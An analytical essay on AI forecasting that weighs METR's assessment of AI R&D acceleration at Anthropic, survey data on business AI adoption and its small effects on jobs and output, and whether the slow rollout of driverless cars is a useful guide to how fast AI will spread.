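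Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8), which they reckon is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

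Readers can't check most of the evidence for that revision because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Other posts reached similar conclusions using the same report, so they add arguments but little independent evidence. These include *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

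The authors' methods also overlap. In August, Kokotajlo felt more confident because three methods of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors admit that their existing views may have influenced such choices.

Since August, they have also forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This makes the forecast clearer, but nobody will be able to score it properly if governments or companies deliberately slow its development.

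### How many firms use AI, and how much

Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ almost threefold, mostly because the surveys count different things.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% | Average to October 2026 |
| Businesses that pay for an AI product | Over half | September 2026 |
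| Firms in four countries whose executives report using AI | 69% | Early 2026 |

The first figure, which was 17.3% in November 2025, is from the US Census Bureau, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated the second from the bureau's data. The third, from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), appears to cover customers of Ramp, a payments company, who may not be typical. The last is from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

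In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about firms' AI use, from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. Measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%. In October 2026 an executive order made the bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which could affect the results again. Anyone scoring a forecast that "half of firms will use AI by 2027" would need to know which survey and wording the forecaster meant.

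These surveys also count a firm that tries a chatbot once a fortnight as an adopter, the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption in American firms as widespread but shallow.

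Use is deepest in software, especially at the AI companies. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its programmers still have to decide what to build and check the results, so they aren't ten times as productive. In a survey in April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as fast at coding, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. METR's measurements with outside programmers were much lower. An early trial found that AI tools slowed them down, and a later study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered the later result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

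### Small effects on jobs and output

Few firms say AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census survey from late 2025 to early 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Most of these firms weren't using AI, so the survey is weak evidence about heavy users. When the bureau first asked, two years earlier, 5.4% reported an effect although only about 5% used AI. Some of the answers are therefore probably noise, or refer to uses that the narrower question about AI use didn't cover.

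*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, also found small effects. AI seemed to be affecting some early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Productivity growth had risen, but mostly for reasons that predated generative AI. Imas partly disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, and thinks revised figures from early 2026 show signs of a productivity gain from AI.

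Building AI has affected the economy more clearly than using it has. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the American economy with and without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. This extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported. With the accompanying stock-market gains included, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

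These estimates leave out any productivity gain from AI. Furman sees signs of one but calls them "debatable and not large". The 0.6% reflects how much companies spent on building AI, not how useful it is. In July, Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to gain much from AI. Furman expected productivity to grow by around 2.5% a year, not the 10% that some in Silicon Valley predict.

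Forecasts have been more accurate about the wider economy than about AI itself. Todd reports that most forecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025; the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their revenue passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI 2027 also predicted limited effects on jobs in 2026, with turmoil among junior programmers but no general collapse in employment.

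It is too early to judge the longer-term forecasts. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that very large gains from AI were hard to foresee, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive gains. Today's small effects fit Acemoglu's view better, but Brynjolfsson's view allows for the gains to come later.

About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, the executives still predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees at similar firms expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

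### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their account, after a better model is built, companies must turn it into reliable products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Each step can only happen so fast, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

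Electricity shows how long adoption can take. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that American factories began to adopt it in the 1890s, but that it didn't overtake steam until around 1920 and the transition lasted until the 1940s. Owners got the full benefit only after they redesigned their factories around electric motors.

One reply is that people already own the phones and computers they need to use AI, and a company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. More than a billion people use AI. Wells notes that businesses have adopted it faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage.

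The number of users is good evidence that AI can reach people quickly. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because many factories had electric motors long before they had better layouts. Hours of use and changes in how firms organise their work would be better evidence, and so far both suggest shallow adoption.

The other main reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can speed up its own development. METR's findings suggest this has begun. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Faster research would not by itself shorten a hospital's approval process or a bank's redesign of its lending. Faster research would matter much more if the resulting AI could do a whole job using the same software and instructions as a person, because a firm could then use it much as it uses a remote worker, with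 less to redesign.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will remain a tool that organisations have to learn to use. The economic figures from 2026 can't settle this, because they measure the effects of AI that still needs a lot of supervision.

### Which causes of delay apply to AI

Robotaxi companies needed permission to carry passengers without a driver. Most chatbots and coding tools need no such permission. Regulation still matters in fields such as medicine, but it may not slow every use there. Kent Applied reports that 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI in autumn 2026, slightly more than businesses overall. The survey doesn't separate writing up notes from making a diagnosis, and a clinic can use AI for notes long before a regulator allows it to make diagnoses on its own.

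AI needs physical equipment, but mostly in data centres rather than in customers' homes. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $41 billion. American companies plan to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, and the whole programme would cost about $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Access to power and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips.

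A shortage of data centres could make AI expensive or limit how much each person can use. It would differ somewhat from a shortage of robotaxis, because one data centre can serve customers in many cities and run a new model without being rebuilt. The vehicle forecasts are more useful for judging plans to build data centres, because reaching 183 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, like automating a tenth of all cars by 2030, depends on permits, factories, finance and demand all keeping pace.

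Liability has probably delayed most uses of AI less than it delayed driverless cars. When a lawyer signs a contract that AI drafted, the lawyer normally remains responsible, much as a driver does in a Level 2 car. Firms can therefore adopt AI without first settling who pays for its mistakes, but they have to keep paying someone to check its work. Removing that person is more like moving from Level 2 to Level 4, and raises the same question of who is responsible when something goes wrong.

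Rare failures matter for the same reason. By May 2026, the best model METR had measured could complete tasks of about three hours 80% of the time, which is far too unreliable for many jobs without supervision. If failures are independent, an agent given five such tasks in a row will complete all five only about a third of the time. Programmers can often catch a failure with an automatic test and try again, but a self-driving car's mistake on a public road or an agent's payment to the wrong supplier is harder to undo.

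AI companies, like carmakers, gain from promising early dates, but their forecasts of capabilities have so far been more accurate than carmakers' forecasts. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. Most other forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. A company's financial interest is therefore a weaker reason to dismiss its forecasts of what its models will be able to do than it was to dismiss forecasts about cars. It is still a good reason for caution about forecasts of sales or savings, which depend on customers the company doesn't control.

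### Where the vehicle record is a useful guide

These differences apply to particular uses, so a single answer for "AI" would be misleading. The table gives a rough judgement for six uses.

| Use | Permission needed first? | Can someone catch errors cheaply? | Is the vehicle record a good guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software with automatic tests | Rarely | Usually | No |
| Research inside an AI company | Rarely | Often | No |
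| Drafting and summarising for a person who checks | Rarely | Often | No |
| Handling payments or insurance claims unsupervised | Sometimes | Sometimes | Partly |
| Diagnosing patients without a doctor | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Robots working among the public | Often | Rarely | Yes |

Using AI for research inside AI companies differs most from the vehicle case. The developer is also the customer, already owns the computers and can start using a new model before releasing it. A panel that added ten years for regulation and fleet replacement would make its forecast worse. AI 2027's shortest dates depend on this use, so the carmakers' failures are weak evidence against them. Doubts about METR's evidence, or about whether the acceleration will continue, are much more relevant.

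AI can read many medical scans, but the economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that hospitals' demand for radiologists has risen because doctors using AI can handle more images. Forecasters could therefore have correctly predicted that AI would match radiologists on a test and still been wrong to predict that it would replace them.

The lag is hardest to estimate for unsupervised office work. A company can install an agent on thousands of computers overnight, much faster than a carmaker could deploy a fleet. But if the agent makes an expensive mistake once in a thousand cases, the company may keep having people check every case. A panel could forecast separately when AI will be able to do the task, when firms will buy it and when they will stop checking its work. The last date matters most for employment, but neither the adoption surveys nor the benchmarks measure it.
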